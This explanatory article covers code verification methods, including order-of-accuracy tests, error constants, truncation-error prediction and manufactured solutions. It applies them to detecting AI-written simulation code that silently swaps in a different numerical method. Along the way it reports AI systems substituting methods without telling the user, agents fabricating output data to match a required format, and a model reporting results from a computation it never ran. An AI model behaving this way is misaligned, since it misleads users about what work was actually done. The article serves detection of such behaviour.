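# How code verification tests reveal that an AI used a different numerical method from the one requested

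## What is a substituted numerical method, and what does code verification check?

Computer simulations of heat flow, fluids or the movement of a drug through the body rely on differential equations, most of which have no exact solution that can be written as a formula. A numerical method approximates the solution by replacing the equations with arithmetic that a computer can finish in a limited number of steps. Several methods usually exist for the same equation, and they differ in accuracy, computing time and the conditions under which they fail, so a person who asks an AI system for a simulation will often name the one to use. Sometimes the system returns code that replaces this requested method with another, called a substituted method, without telling the user.

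Code verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly. Computational scientists designed these tests to find programming mistakes, long before AI systems wrote simulation code, but some can also reveal a substituted method.

### One request and one delivery

Suppose a user wants the temperature inside a slab of material as it cools, and asks for the Crank-Nicolson method. The slab obeys the one-dimensional heat equation,

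$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial t} = \alpha \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial x^2},$$

where φ is the temperature, x the position, t the time and α a constant of the material. The code that comes back uses a simpler method, forward Euler. Both methods work on a grid, a finite set of points a distance Δx apart at which the program stores the temperature, and both advance the solution by a time step Δt. Both also replace the second derivative at grid point i with the same difference between neighbouring temperatures,

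$$D_i = \frac{\phi_{i-1} - 2\phi_i + \phi_{i+1}}{\Delta x^2}.$$

They part company over the moment at which they evaluate it. Forward Euler uses the temperatures at the old time level m, which the program already has:

$$\phi_i^{m+1} = \phi_i^m + \alpha \Delta t \, D_i^m.$$

Crank-Nicolson takes the average of the old and the new level:

$$\phi_i^{m+1} = \phi_i^m + \frac{\alpha \Delta t}{2}\left(D_i^m + D_i^{m+1}\right).$$

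Forward Euler is an explicit method because its formula gives each new temperature directly. Crank-Nicolson is implicit. The unknown new temperatures appear on both sides of its equation, so the program has to solve a system of linear equations at every step.

Recktenwald (2004), in *Finite-Difference Approximations to the Heat Equation*, ran forward Euler and Crank-Nicolson on a problem with a known answer. The slab has length 1 and α = 0.1, its ends stay at zero, and the starting temperature is a single arch of a sine curve, which keeps its shape and decays. With 20 grid points and nine time steps up to t = 0.5, the error over the whole grid (the square root of the summed squares) was 0.024 for forward Euler and 0.0019 for Crank-Nicolson, a factor of about thirteen. The plots still look alike, and the user sees only one of them. Both methods preserve the sine shape on this problem and get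 only its height slightly wrong, so the results can be compared by calculating each height by hand. The exact height at t = 0.5 is 0.6105, while Crank-Nicolson gives 0.6111 and forward Euler 0.6027. On a plot eight centimetres tall, with an axis that ends at 0.7, the two curves lie about a millimetre apart.

That forward Euler run was already unstable. The method is stable only while r = αΔt/Δx² stays below 1/2, and here r was 2. Above the limit, tiny errors grow from step to step. When Recktenwald doubled the length of the run to t = 1, the curve broke into visible oscillations and the error rose to 0.107. Crank-Nicolson has no such limit on this equation, so a longer run would have revealed the substitution. With 37 time steps instead of 9, forward Euler stays within its limit and a longer run gives no such warning. The two heights are then 0.6092 and 0.6112, a quarter of a millimetre apart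 on the same plot.

### Two sources of error, and the order of a method

The gap between 0.6027 and 0.6105 is almost entirely discretization error, the difference between the exact solution of the equations and the solution computed on a finite grid or with finite time steps. Rounding error arises because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, about sixteen in the usual format. It is normally far too small to matter, but it started the oscillations above. At Recktenwald's settings for the longer run, each step multiplied the fastest-growing part of the rounding error by roughly 6.5, so nineteen steps were enough for it to grow from the sixteenth decimal place to the size of the solution. The user has little control over rounding error, as Wu and Mitchell point out in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms* (2019), but can reduce discretization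 error by using a smaller step.

How fast it shrinks depends on the method. The formal order is the power p at which, according to theory, the discretization error falls with the step size h. In a first-order method, half the step leaves half the error; in a second-order method it leaves a quarter. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, derives the order of the forward Euler scheme by writing each neighbouring temperature as a Taylor series around one grid point and putting the series back into the formula. Most terms reproduce the heat equation. The leftovers are

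$$-\frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial t^2}\,\Delta t + \frac{\alpha}{12}\frac{\partial^4 \phi}{\partial x^4}\,\Delta x^2$$

and smaller terms, which makes the method first order in time and second order in space. Crank-Nicolson balances its difference around the middle of the time step, where the term in Δt cancels, so it is second order in both.

### Verification and validation

In everyday English, verification and validation mean the same thing, but engineers distinguish them. *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache's short version: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics." Engineers also divide verification into two kinds. Roy describes code verification as the attempt to ensure that a program contains no mistakes and its algorithm no inconsistencies. Solution verification measures the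 numerical error in one particular run. A team can verify a code more or less once for a given set of options, at least on smooth problems, but it has to repeat solution verification for every run that differs much from the earlier ones. Validation compares the results with experiment to test whether the equations fit reality. For the slab, code verification would examine the program that is supposed to use Crank-Nicolson, solution verification would measure the error at t = 0.5 with 20 grid points, and validation would test whether a real slab has a constant α and ends that stay at zero.

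They also want verification to come first, because a programming error and a weak algorithm can cancel each other in a particular comparison with experiment and make the code look accurate. A substituted method can go unnoticed in the same way. If the measured temperatures have an error of two per cent, forward Euler's 0.6027 agrees with them as well as Crank-Nicolson's 0.6111 does.

The official definition of verification does not quite fit AI-written code. The American aeronautics and mechanical engineering societies define it as a check that the implementation matches the *developer's* description of the model and its solution, presumably assuming that the developer also chose the method. When the user chooses the method and an AI system writes the code, the program can match what the AI set out to build without using the method the user requested. Oberkampf and Trucano come closer to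 the user's problem when they describe the goal of testing numerical algorithms as evidence that they are "implemented correctly and functioning as intended". A substituted method can be implemented correctly and still not function as intended, if the intention is the user's.

A related failure is code that solves the wrong equations. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, a paper from May 2026, uses the term "intent fidelity" for the match between generated simulation code and the physics the user specified. It proposes reconstructing the differential equation that the code encodes and comparing it with the intended one. This comparison would find no error in the slab example, because forward Euler and Crank-Nicolson approximate the same heat equation.

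### Why a substitution is different from a bug

A bug is a mistake in carrying out a method. The forward Euler code in the example may have no bugs. Every line may be right, the answer may approach the exact solution as the steps shrink, and the program may behave as textbooks say forward Euler should. A test that checks only whether the answer is right within some tolerance will correctly pass it. The fault is that the code uses a different method from the one requested.

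A substituted method can look the same as a bug. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford treat Crank-Nicolson and forward Euler as members of one family, the θ-method, which gives the new time level a weight of θ and the old level a weight of 1 − θ. Setting θ = 1/2 gives Crank-Nicolson, and θ = 0 gives forward Euler. If someone types 0 instead of 1/2, the program could be described as a Crank-Nicolson code with a bug or as a correct forward Euler code, and its output can't show which description is right.

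Wu and Mitchell faced a similar question when they planted bugs in small programs to try out a testing technique. In one version of a program for Simpson's rule, a fourth-order method for computing integrals, the "bug" made the step smaller than the user had set. Another version added an error that shrank as the fourth power of the step, as the method's own error does. They concluded that a test of the order would catch neither, and that it was debatable whether the two programs should count as buggy at all. Perhaps they should not, but both are still wrong answers to a user who asked for Simpson's rule with a given step.

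### The kinds of substitution

AI systems can identify a method without coding it correctly. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to rebuild the computations from scratch. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for identifying the formulas and algorithms in the papers and 43% for code that faithfully carried them out. Substitutions and ordinary errors both lower the second score, so it doesn't give a rate for either, but it is low enough that both could be common.

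A lower-order substitute is a method whose error shrinks more slowly under refinement than that of the requested method. Forward Euler is a lower-order substitute for Crank-Nicolson. Backward Euler, the θ-method with θ = 1, is another, and it is harder to notice because it is implicit and stable at any time step, so no oscillation will reveal the substitution. Its error in Recktenwald's run was 0.027, close to forward Euler's.

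A same-order substitute is a method whose error shrinks at the same rate as that of the requested method. For Crank-Nicolson, one example is the second-order backward differentiation formula, which computes the new temperatures from two earlier time levels. The methods usually differ in their error constant, the factor C in error ≈ C hᵖ. Two methods can therefore have different errors at the same step size, even if halving the step cuts both errors to a quarter.

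A user may also ask for a fixed time step and get code that calls a library routine that chooses its own. Such adaptive routines estimate their error and adjust the step to keep the estimate under a tolerance. The requested step size may then control only the times at which the program prints results. Omote asked five language models to write code simulating the anaesthetic propofol with fourth-order Runge-Kutta, a standard time-stepping method, and a fixed step of one second.

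Other substitutions replace a component within the scheme. Crank-Nicolson requires solving a linear system at each step, and a user might ask for a particular iterative solver, which improves a guess until the change is small, but receive direct elimination. The time-stepping formula stays the same, and so do the temperatures, apart from rounding error and the error left when the iteration stops.

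In the most extreme case, the program runs no numerical method and returns stored values instead. Qiu and colleagues saw agents fabricate output data to satisfy the required file format. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) collects related cases in which a model reported results from a computation it never ran. One model reported an output of 3.87, 1.515 and 7.387, but its code, which had a formula the wrong way round, would have given about 4.63 at the two-hour mark. For the slab, the program could evaluate the known sine formula. Its error would then be practically zero, which is suspicious because Crank-Nicolson cannot be that accurate.

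### Four levels of testing

Wu and Mitchell, like Roy before them, list four levels of testing for numerical code in order of increasing strictness. The lowest is expert judgement, in which an expert looks at the output and decides whether it seems right. The delivered forward Euler code passes this test because its curve is smooth, symmetric and lower than at the start, as it should be for a cooling slab.

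Error measurement compares the output with a known answer, and an expert decides whether the difference is small enough. Forward Euler is off by 1.3% at the peak of the curve. Many engineers would accept that error, and the others might ask for a smaller time step rather than suspect the method. The next level, convergence, checks that the error keeps falling over runs with smaller and smaller time steps. Forward Euler passes this check too, provided the steps stay within its stability limit, because it is a legitimate method that converges.

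Only the order-of-accuracy test measures how quickly the error shrinks as the time step or grid spacing decreases. Halving the time step should cut the time-stepping error to a quarter in a Crank-Nicolson code, but will cut it to about half in the delivered code. The tester has to shrink the time step alone, on a grid fine enough to keep the spatial error negligible. Both methods are second order in space, so refining only the grid would show the same rate for either. Roy recommends the order test as the standard for accepting a code because it is the hardest to satisfy and so the most sensitive to mistakes.

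Comparing the measured order with the expected one still requires judgement. Wu and Mitchell ask whether a fourth-order method counts as correct if its measured order is 3.95, or 3.89. This matters less for a lower-order substitute, because formal orders are mostly whole numbers and a measured order near one is hard to mistake for two. The comparison can't detect a substitute of the same order, because the measured order will match the expected one. To catch a lower-order substitute, the tester also has to take the expected order from the user's request. A tester who instead recognizes forward Euler in the delivered file and looks up its formal order will expect one, measure one and pass the code.

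## What do the rate and the size of the error say about the method?

To measure the order, a tester runs the delivered code at least twice and changes only the step size. For small steps the discretization error e is close to C hᵖ, so a coarse run with step h₁ and a fine run with step h₂ give

$$e_1 \approx C h_1^p, \qquad e_2 \approx C h_2^p.$$

Dividing one by the other removes the unknown C, and taking logarithms isolates the exponent:

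$$p = \frac{\ln(e_1/e_2)}{\ln r}, \qquad r = \frac{h_1}{h_2}.$$

Here r is the refinement ratio, usually 2, not the stability number r of the heat equation. The resulting p is the observed order. The error can come from a single point, such as the peak of the temperature curve, or, as Roy notes, from a norm, which combines the errors at all grid points into one number.

This formula needs the exact solution. If nobody knows it, a third run can take its place. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the results of a coarse, a medium and a fine run, each finer than the last by the same ratio r. The exact value drops out when the tester subtracts one result from the next:

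$$p = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{f_2 - f_1}{f_3 - f_2}\right)}{\ln r}.$$

For unequal ratios Roy gives an equation that has to be solved by iteration.

Without the exact solution, the tester can't tell whether the results approach the right answer. The three-run formula measures how quickly they approach each other, and a faulty program can converge to a wrong value at the expected rate. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* treats the limit, the value the results converge to, as another unknown to estimate along with p and C, and the tester has to assume that the results approach it steadily from one side. Not having the exact solution matters less when looking for a substituted method than when looking for a bug, because a substituted method usually converges to the right answer and only its rate of convergence is in doubt.

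### A worked example

The equation y′ = −y with y(0) = 1 describes simple decay, such as a drug leaving the blood at a rate proportional to the amount remaining. At t = 1 the exact solution is e⁻¹, or 0.367879. Forward Euler multiplies y by 1 − h at every step, so ten steps give 0.9¹⁰ = 0.348678 and twenty give 0.95²⁰ = 0.358486. The errors are 0.0192 and 0.0094. Their ratio is 2.044, so the observed order is ln(2.044)/ln 2 = 1.03.

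Classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta evaluates the slope four times per step and takes a weighted average. On this equation, each step multiplies y by 1 − h + h²/2 − h³/6 + h⁴/24, the first five terms of the series for e⁻ʰ. Its errors are 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, so the observed order is 4.06. The table adds a 40-step run and two second-order methods, Crank-Nicolson and the second-order backward differentiation formula (BDF2). BDF2 is started with the exact value at the end of the first step.

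| Method | Error, 10 steps | Error, 20 steps | Error, 40 steps | Order, 10 to 20 | Order, 20 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 1.92 × 10⁻² | 9.39 × 10⁻³ | 4.65 × 10⁻³ | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| BDF2 | 1.12 × 10⁻³ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.52 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Crank-Nicolson | 3.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.92 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Runge-Kutta | 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.06 | 4.03 |

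The three-run formula, applied to forward Euler's results without any reference to e⁻¹, gives 1.05.

The whole-number orders come from counting powers of h, which *On the Spatial and Temporal Order of Convergence of Hyperbolic PDEs* (Bishnu, Petersen and Quaife, 2021) does for a range of time integrators. Forward Euler matches the Taylor series of the solution up to the term in h, so a single step leaves an error of order h². Reaching t = 1 takes 1/h steps, so the accumulated error is of order h. Runge-Kutta matches the series up to the term in h⁴, so its error is of order h⁵ for a single step and h⁴ at t = 1.

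A user who doesn't measure the order may also misjudge the accuracy. Engineers often estimate the error of the finer run by Richardson extrapolation, which divides the difference between the two runs by rᵖ − 1. Suppose the user asked for Runge-Kutta, received forward Euler and assumes that the order p is 4. The runs with 10 and 20 steps differ by 0.0098. Dividing this by 2⁴ − 1, or 15, gives an estimated error of 0.00065, but the true error is about fourteen times that.

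When an adaptive library routine uses h only to set its output times, its tolerance determines the error, which stays about the same whether the user asks for 10, 20 or 40 steps. The ratio e₁/e₂ then stays near 1 and the observed order near zero, or both vary erratically if the routine interpolates between its own steps. The tester can confirm that the code uses such a routine by keeping h fixed and tightening the tolerance, which should reduce the error.

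The pattern changes if the program restarts the routine at every printing time. The routine can't step past the end of each interval, so h controls the error once it is shorter than the step the routine would have chosen. The observed order is then that of the library method, which is five for the widely used Dormand-Prince routine. A user who asked for fourth-order Runge-Kutta could easily see this as a better result than expected and miss that the program used a different method.

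### How forward Euler passes for a second-order method

The heat equation has two step sizes, and a careless choice of how to refine them can hide a lower-order substitute. Write μ for αΔt/Δx², the number that forward Euler has to keep at or below 1/2 to stay stable. Because the heat equation makes the second time derivative of φ equal to α² times its fourth space derivative, forward Euler's two leading error terms combine into one:

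$$\frac{\alpha \Delta x^2}{12}\,(1 - 6\mu)\,\frac{\partial^4 \phi}{\partial x^4}.$$

If the tester halves Δx and quarters Δt, μ stays constant and the whole expression shrinks as Δx², so forward Euler looks second order. Lakoba points out in *The Heat equation in one spatial dimension*, lecture notes from the University of Vermont, that stability limits the time step in proportion to the square of the grid spacing. A tester who wants to keep a forward Euler code stable during refinement will therefore probably choose the same ratio of steps that makes it look second order.

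On Recktenwald's slab, forward Euler and Crank-Nicolson have nearly the same observed order when μ is held at 1/2. With 10, 20 and 40 grid intervals and 10, 40 and 160 time steps up to t = 0.5, forward Euler's errors in the height of the sine curve are 0.00507, 0.00125 and 0.00031, which give observed orders of 2.02 and 2.01. Crank-Nicolson, run on the two coarser grids with the same time steps, has errors of 0.00241 and 0.00062 and an observed order of 1.97. Forward Euler's observed order is, if anything, closer to the requested order of 2.

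At μ = 1/6 the bracket vanishes, leaving only fourth-order terms in Δx. Lakoba derives this choice, a time step of Δx²/6 when α is 1, to make the explicit method more accurate. Going from 10 intervals and 30 time steps to 20 intervals and 120 time steps reduces the error on the slab from 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, an observed order of 4.01. The cancellation depends on the slab having no heat source. A source adds its own derivatives to the relation between the time and space terms, and the order generally drops back to two. Tests with a manufactured solution add such a source to the equations, so they usually avoid the cancellation, but a different method can still show second order and pass as the one requested.

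Backward Euler has no stability limit, and it can still pass a test for second-order accuracy even though it is only first-order in time. In *Verification of Convergence Rates of Numerical Solutions for Parabolic Equations*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested it on the heat equation, calling it the fully implicit scheme and halving the time step and grid spacing together. Starting from 800 grid intervals and 512 time steps, they observed an order of 1.04. Starting from 100 intervals and 131,072 time steps, they observed an order of 2.00, because the time steps were so short that nearly all the error came from the grid. They found the same effect with the Allen-Cahn equation, which models phase separation, observing orders of 1.00 to 1.01 from one starting point and 2.00 from another. Further halving would eventually bring the order down to one, but few testers keep refining once they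 see the order they expected.

Joint refinement can also hide substitutes of higher order. Bishnu and colleagues show that when Δt and Δx shrink in a constant ratio, the observed order approaches the smaller of the two formal orders. If a user asks for fourth-order Runge-Kutta in time and second-order differences in space, but the code uses a second-order time integrator, the observed order is two, just as it would be for the requested code.

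### Refining time and space separately

Jeong and colleagues recommend separate tests in time and space. The time test, which keeps the grid fixed, is the relevant one for detecting a substituted time integrator, but the tester can't put its errors directly into the two-run formula.

On the slab with 20 grid intervals, forward Euler with 40, 80, 160 and 320 time steps gives errors of −0.00125, −0.00031, +0.00016 and +0.00039 in the height. The two-run formula then gives orders of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.3. The grid contributes a constant error of +0.00062, while the time-stepping error is negative and shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the two partly cancel near the middle of the series. As a result, the first halving of the time step below the stability limit misleadingly gives order 2, which a tester would expect from Crank-Nicolson. Bishnu and colleagues report something similar for equations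 of waves and transport, where refinement in time alone can make the error grow steadily.

A finer grid solves the problem for backward Euler, but not for forward Euler, because forward Euler's stability limit requires a smaller time step as the grid spacing shrinks. Even at the largest stable time step, the error term in Δt is only three times as large as the term in Δx², however fine the grid.

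Subtracting one run's result from another works better and doesn't require the exact solution. The grid error is the same in every run on the same grid, so it cancels, and the tester can use the three-run formula with Δt as the step. Successive halvings of the time step change forward Euler's height by 0.000936, 0.000465 and 0.000232, which gives observed orders of 1.01 and 1.00. For Crank-Nicolson, the first two changes are 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, which gives an order of 2.00.

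### False alarms

A correct program can also show the wrong order. Jeong and colleagues ran Crank-Nicolson on a grid of 100 intervals with 1, 2, 4 and 8 time steps. The error fell from 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.73 × 10⁻⁶, then rose to 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.02 × 10⁻⁵, giving observed orders of 2.06, −1.20 and −0.19. With still more steps, the order settled at zero. A user might conclude that the AI system had ignored the time step, as an adaptive routine would. But the method was so accurate in time that the grid error dominated beyond two steps. The changes between successive errors still show second-order convergence. Because the first error has the opposite sign from the others, these changes are 4.00 × 10⁻⁵, 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, each a quarter of the one before.

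Steps can also be too large. The formula for p assumes that the leading error term dominates, which holds only for step sizes in the asymptotic range. On y′ = −y, a correct fourth-order Runge-Kutta code with 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps gives orders of 4.61, 4.30 and 4.15 instead of 4, because the next term of the error is still significant at such large steps.

Very small steps make rounding error significant. With 4,000 steps, the same Runge-Kutta code should have a discretization error of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers near 0.37 in the usual computer format. The measured error is then all rounding, so the observed order is meaningless. Roy recommends keeping rounding error at least 100 times smaller than discretization error, which limits the tester to several hundred steps at most on this problem. Forward Euler is far less accurate, so its limit is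 too high to interfere with the test.

Roy applies the same factor of 100 to the error left when an iterative solver stops early, which can affect Crank-Nicolson. In the slab example, the second halving of the time step changed the Crank-Nicolson answer by 7.1 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver that stops at an error of 10⁻⁶ could hide the effect the tester wants to measure. It is also unsafe to stop when successive guesses barely differ, because a slowly converging solver also produces small changes. Roy prefers to substitute the current guess into the discretized equations and measure how far they are from balancing.

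The solution itself may cause a low observed order. Taylor series need derivatives, and a solution with a kink or a jump doesn't have them everywhere. A correct second-order code can therefore show a lower order near a shock wave.

### How close is close enough?

The first section left open whether 3.89 is a pass for a fourth-order method, and the textbooks are vague about it. Wu and Mitchell quote Knupp and Salari, who tell testers not to expect agreement beyond two or three significant figures, and Oberkampf and Roy, who expect more than about two only on the simplest problems. A literal two-figure standard would fail 3.89, because it rounds to 3.9 instead of 4.0, but I doubt either pair intended that.

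The trend in the observed order over several refinements is more informative than any single value. In the Runge-Kutta runs above, the difference between the observed order and 4 roughly halves each time the step does: 0.61, 0.30, 0.15. By contrast, a code whose error is h⁴ + 0.00027h² uses a fourth-order method with slight second-order contamination, perhaps from a less accurate formula at one boundary. Its observed order is 3.89 between h = 0.1 and 0.05, drops to 3.63 and 3.07 over the next two halvings, and eventually falls to 2. A correct code that starts at 3.89 would move towards 4 instead, so one more refinement is usually enough to tell the two apart.

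Roy allows refinement ratios as small as 1.1 on simple grids, since a small ratio makes it easier to keep every run in the asymptotic range. But the formula for the observed order divides by ln r, so a small ratio magnifies noise. If a stray error changes e₁/e₂ by 1%, the observed order moves by 0.014 at a ratio of 2 and by 0.10 at a ratio of 1.1. A tester who measures 3.89 with the smaller ratio therefore has little reason to worry.

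### Telling apart methods of equal order

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, claim that their order test can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. The test can't detect the substitution of another method of the same order. If an AI uses BDF2 instead of Crank-Nicolson, for example, the code passes with an observed order of 1.97. Crank-Nicolson would have given 2.00, and no sensible tolerance separates the two.

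The sizes of their errors do differ. On y′ = −y, each Crank-Nicolson step multiplies y by

$$\frac{1 - h/2}{1 + h/2} \approx e^{-h - h^3/12},$$

and after 1/h steps the result is too small by about e⁻¹h²/12. The error constant C is therefore e⁻¹/12, or 0.031. The BDF2 formula is

$$\frac{3y_{n+1} - 4y_n + y_{n-1}}{2h} = -y_{n+1},$$

and the same analysis gives e⁻¹/3, four times as much. In the table BDF2's error is 3.65 times Crank-Nicolson's at 10 steps, 3.84 times at 20 and 3.92 times at 40. At 100 steps the factor is 3.97.

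To identify the method from the size of the error, the tester has to calculate the requested method's expected error beforehand. For Crank-Nicolson with 20 steps, the error predicted from the constant is 7.66 × 10⁻⁵. A Crank-Nicolson code gives 7.67 × 10⁻⁵, and BDF2 gives 2.94 × 10⁻⁴. Without the prediction, the tester would not know that the BDF2 error, though small, is too large for Crank-Nicolson.

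The mismatch shows that the code isn't plain Crank-Nicolson, but it may not identify the substitute, because the same BDF2 formula can have different error constants in two programs. BDF2 needs two earlier values and has only one at the start, so programmers have to choose how to produce the other. If they use one step of backward Euler, the method remains second order, but its error at 20 steps becomes 3.97 × 10⁻⁴, about five times Crank-Nicolson's, and the result is now too large instead of too small.

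The sign of the error is worth recording, although most error norms discard it, because it can help distinguish methods of the same order, such as forward and backward Euler. With ten steps on y′ = −y, their error magnitudes are 0.0192 and 0.0177, close enough to confuse, and their observed orders are 1.03 and 0.97. However, forward Euler gives a result below the exact value, while backward Euler gives one above it.

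Some methods share even the error constant on a simple problem. The explicit midpoint method uses the slope halfway through the step, and Heun's method averages the slopes at its two ends. On y′ = −y both multiply y by 1 − h + h²/2 at each step, so their results are identical apart from rounding. The formula that Bishnu and colleagues derive for the midpoint method shows why. Part of its leading error depends on the curvature of the equation's right-hand side, which is zero for −y. On y′ = −y² that part is nonzero and has a different coefficient for each method, and for small steps the midpoint error is one and a half times Heun's. A tester therefore needs a nonlinear problem to tell such similar methods apart.

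### Predicting the error in advance

Working out an error constant by hand is easy for y′ = −y but tedious for a real solver. *Rigorous Code Verification* (Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan, 2019) turns the idea into a general procedure aimed at the same-order bugs that the order test misses. The tester calculates the local truncation error, which is the amount by which the exact solution fails to satisfy the discretized equations, and compares it with the error the code makes on a given grid. The calculation needs the derivatives of the exact solution, which are known for a manufactured solution because the tester chose it.

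The truncation error comes from modified equation analysis, which works out the equation that a numerical method solves in effect, leftover terms included. For forward Euler on y′ = −y, that equation is

$$y' = -\left(1 + \frac{h}{2} + \frac{h^2}{3} + \frac{h^3}{4} + \dots\right) y.$$

With ten steps, the method's result differs from e⁻¹ by 0.0192. The h/2 term accounts for all but 0.00126 of that error. Adding the next term reduces the remainder to 0.000095, and adding the one after that reduces it to 0.0000076. If the code had used backward Euler, the h/2 term would have had the opposite sign and the prediction would have failed.

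Mousseau and colleagues applied the procedure to a code for conservation of mass. Once they included the higher-order terms, the prediction and the result agreed to within the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. In *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan used a code they had built for the shallow water equations, which describe flow in rivers and coastal seas. They also ran both tests on a first-order method with a first-order coding error. The faulty code passed the order test, but the comparison with the predicted truncation error revealed the mistake. They claim that their procedure detects every coding error that affects the implementation of the scheme, which is a strong claim to base on codes the researchers wrote themselves. However, the same logic applies when an AI substitutes a different method, provided that the tester derives the prediction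 from the requested one.

Harmless choices, such as a different boundary formula or another way to start BDF2, will also break the match. The tester then has to find out whether the discrepancy comes from such a choice or from a different method, which normally means reading the code.

*Code Verification for Practically Singular Equations* (2022) shows that truncation error is not always the best quantity to compare. In singular systems, whose equations don't determine a unique solution, measuring truncation error by inserting the exact solution into the discretized equations fails to detect coding errors of certain orders. The discretization error of a suitably chosen solution works better for these systems.

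*Sparse Identification of Truncation Errors* (2019) works backward from a simulation's output to the modified equation, using regression to pick the best-fitting terms from a library of candidates. The paper tests this only on three known schemes, after confirming with manufactured solutions that their orders were 1, 2 and 2. The terms recovered from a delivered solver could be compared with those of the requested method. However, accuracy in the paper's tests varied with the simulation grid, so a poor match could come from the regression as easily as from a substituted method.

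## How does the method of manufactured solutions supply a known answer?

A tester needs an exact solution to measure the size and sign of an error, but most equations that people simulate have none. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester first picks a function, then inserts it into the differential equation and calculates what is left over. Adding the leftover to the equation as a source term gives a new equation that the function solves exactly. The code then solves this new equation on finer and finer grids, and the tester compares the results with the function.

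The program receives only the source term, the starting values and the boundary values, and has to recover the chosen function everywhere else with its own numerical method. The method of manufactured solutions is therefore not circular, although it can sound that way, and Roache (2019) recalls in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that even senior researchers misunderstood it at first.

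Roache and Steinberg published the first systematic account of the method in 1984. They had used the algebra program Macsyma to write about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran for fitting curved grids to three-dimensional shapes. Nobody could have checked those lines by reading them, but the grid refinement test verified the code. According to *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Roy, Nelson and colleagues, 2004), Oberkampf and Blottner named the method later.

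### A worked case: Burgers' equation

Burgers' equation is a one-dimensional stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx} + s.$$

Here u is the velocity, ν the viscosity and s the source term, which is normally zero; the subscripts denote derivatives. The term u uₓ is advection, the transport of the fluid's velocity by the fluid itself, and the term with ν is diffusion, which smooths out differences. Roache takes a sine wave on top of a constant as the manufactured solution. With his constants set to 2 and 1, it is

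$$u = 2 + \sin z, \qquad z = x - t.$$

The derivatives are easy to write down:

$$u_t = -\cos z, \qquad u\,u_x = (2 + \sin z)\cos z, \qquad u_{xx} = -\sin z.$$

Putting them into the equation gives the source:

$$s = u_t + u\,u_x - \nu\,u_{xx} = (1 + \sin z)\cos z + \nu \sin z.$$

The tester adds this expression to the code, starts the run from 2 + sin x, and sets the velocity to 2 − sin t at x = 0 and to 2 + sin(1 − t) at x = 1. If the code is right, its output approaches 2 + sin(x − t) as the tester refines the grid. The source term for a larger system of equations can fill a page, so testers derive it with software, which can also write the code for it.

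Suppose the user asked for second-order central differences in the advection term and received first-order upwind differences instead. The central formula uses the neighbours on both sides of a grid point, and the upwind formula uses the point itself and the neighbour on the side the flow comes from:

$$\text{central: } \frac{u_{i+1} - u_{i-1}}{2\Delta x}, \qquad \text{upwind: } \frac{u_i - u_{i-1}}{\Delta x}.$$

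The manufactured velocity lies between 1 and 3, so the flow always comes from the left. Taylor series give the leading error that each formula brings into the advection term:

$$\text{central: } \frac{\Delta x^2}{6}\,u\,u_{xxx}, \qquad \text{upwind: } -\frac{\Delta x}{2}\,u\,u_{xx}.$$

At Δx = 0.1, the central error is at most 0.0037 and the upwind error at most 0.15. Halving the grid spacing reduces these bounds to 0.0009 and 0.075. If the time steps are short enough to add negligible error, the tester should therefore observe an order of two from the requested scheme and one from the substitute. Pang (2026), in *FrFNO*, measured almost the same orders while checking a solver for a relative of Burgers' equation with fractional derivatives. The spatial order was 0.992 with first-order upwind advection and 2.000 with diffusion alone.

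The upwind error has the same form as the diffusion term, so the delivered code behaves as if the fluid had an extra viscosity of uΔx/2. For u = 2 and Δx = 0.1, the extra viscosity is 0.1, so a user who set ν to 0.1 would in effect simulate a fluid twice as viscous, and the plot would look only a little smoother.

The observed order may not approach one immediately. An upwind code that treats diffusion with second-order differences has an error of the form aΔx + bΔx². If b is ten times a, repeatedly halving Δx from 0.1 gives observed orders of 1.42, 1.26 and 1.15. Roache describes Roy's remedy, which adds another grid and solves for both coefficients. When a and b have opposite signs, the error can grow as the grid is refined before it shrinks.

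Roache would still accept a code whose observed order differs from theory and call it verified at the observed order. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how accurate a program is. A user who asked for a second-order scheme needs a stricter standard, because under Roache's the upwind code would count as verified at order one.

Code that solves the wrong equation fails more plainly. The function 2 + sin(x − t) also solves uₜ + uₓ = 0, the equation for a wave moving at constant speed, without a source term. If the AI had written code for that simpler equation with the same diffusion term, the Burgers source would make the code converge to a different solution. The error would level off at a fixed size as the grid is refined, and the observed order would fall to zero. This works only if the tester derives the source from the equation the user requested, not the one in the delivered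 file.

### Choosing the function

The function doesn't have to be realistic, since the test concerns only mathematics, and realism can even cause problems. *Comprehensive Code Verification Techniques for Finite Volume CFD Codes* (Veluri, Roy and Luke, 2012) describes earlier work by Eça and co-workers, who built functions that resembled turbulent flow along a wall. Their tests often became unstable, showed a reduced order, or gave errors that didn't shrink at all. Veluri and colleagues used plain sines and cosines instead.

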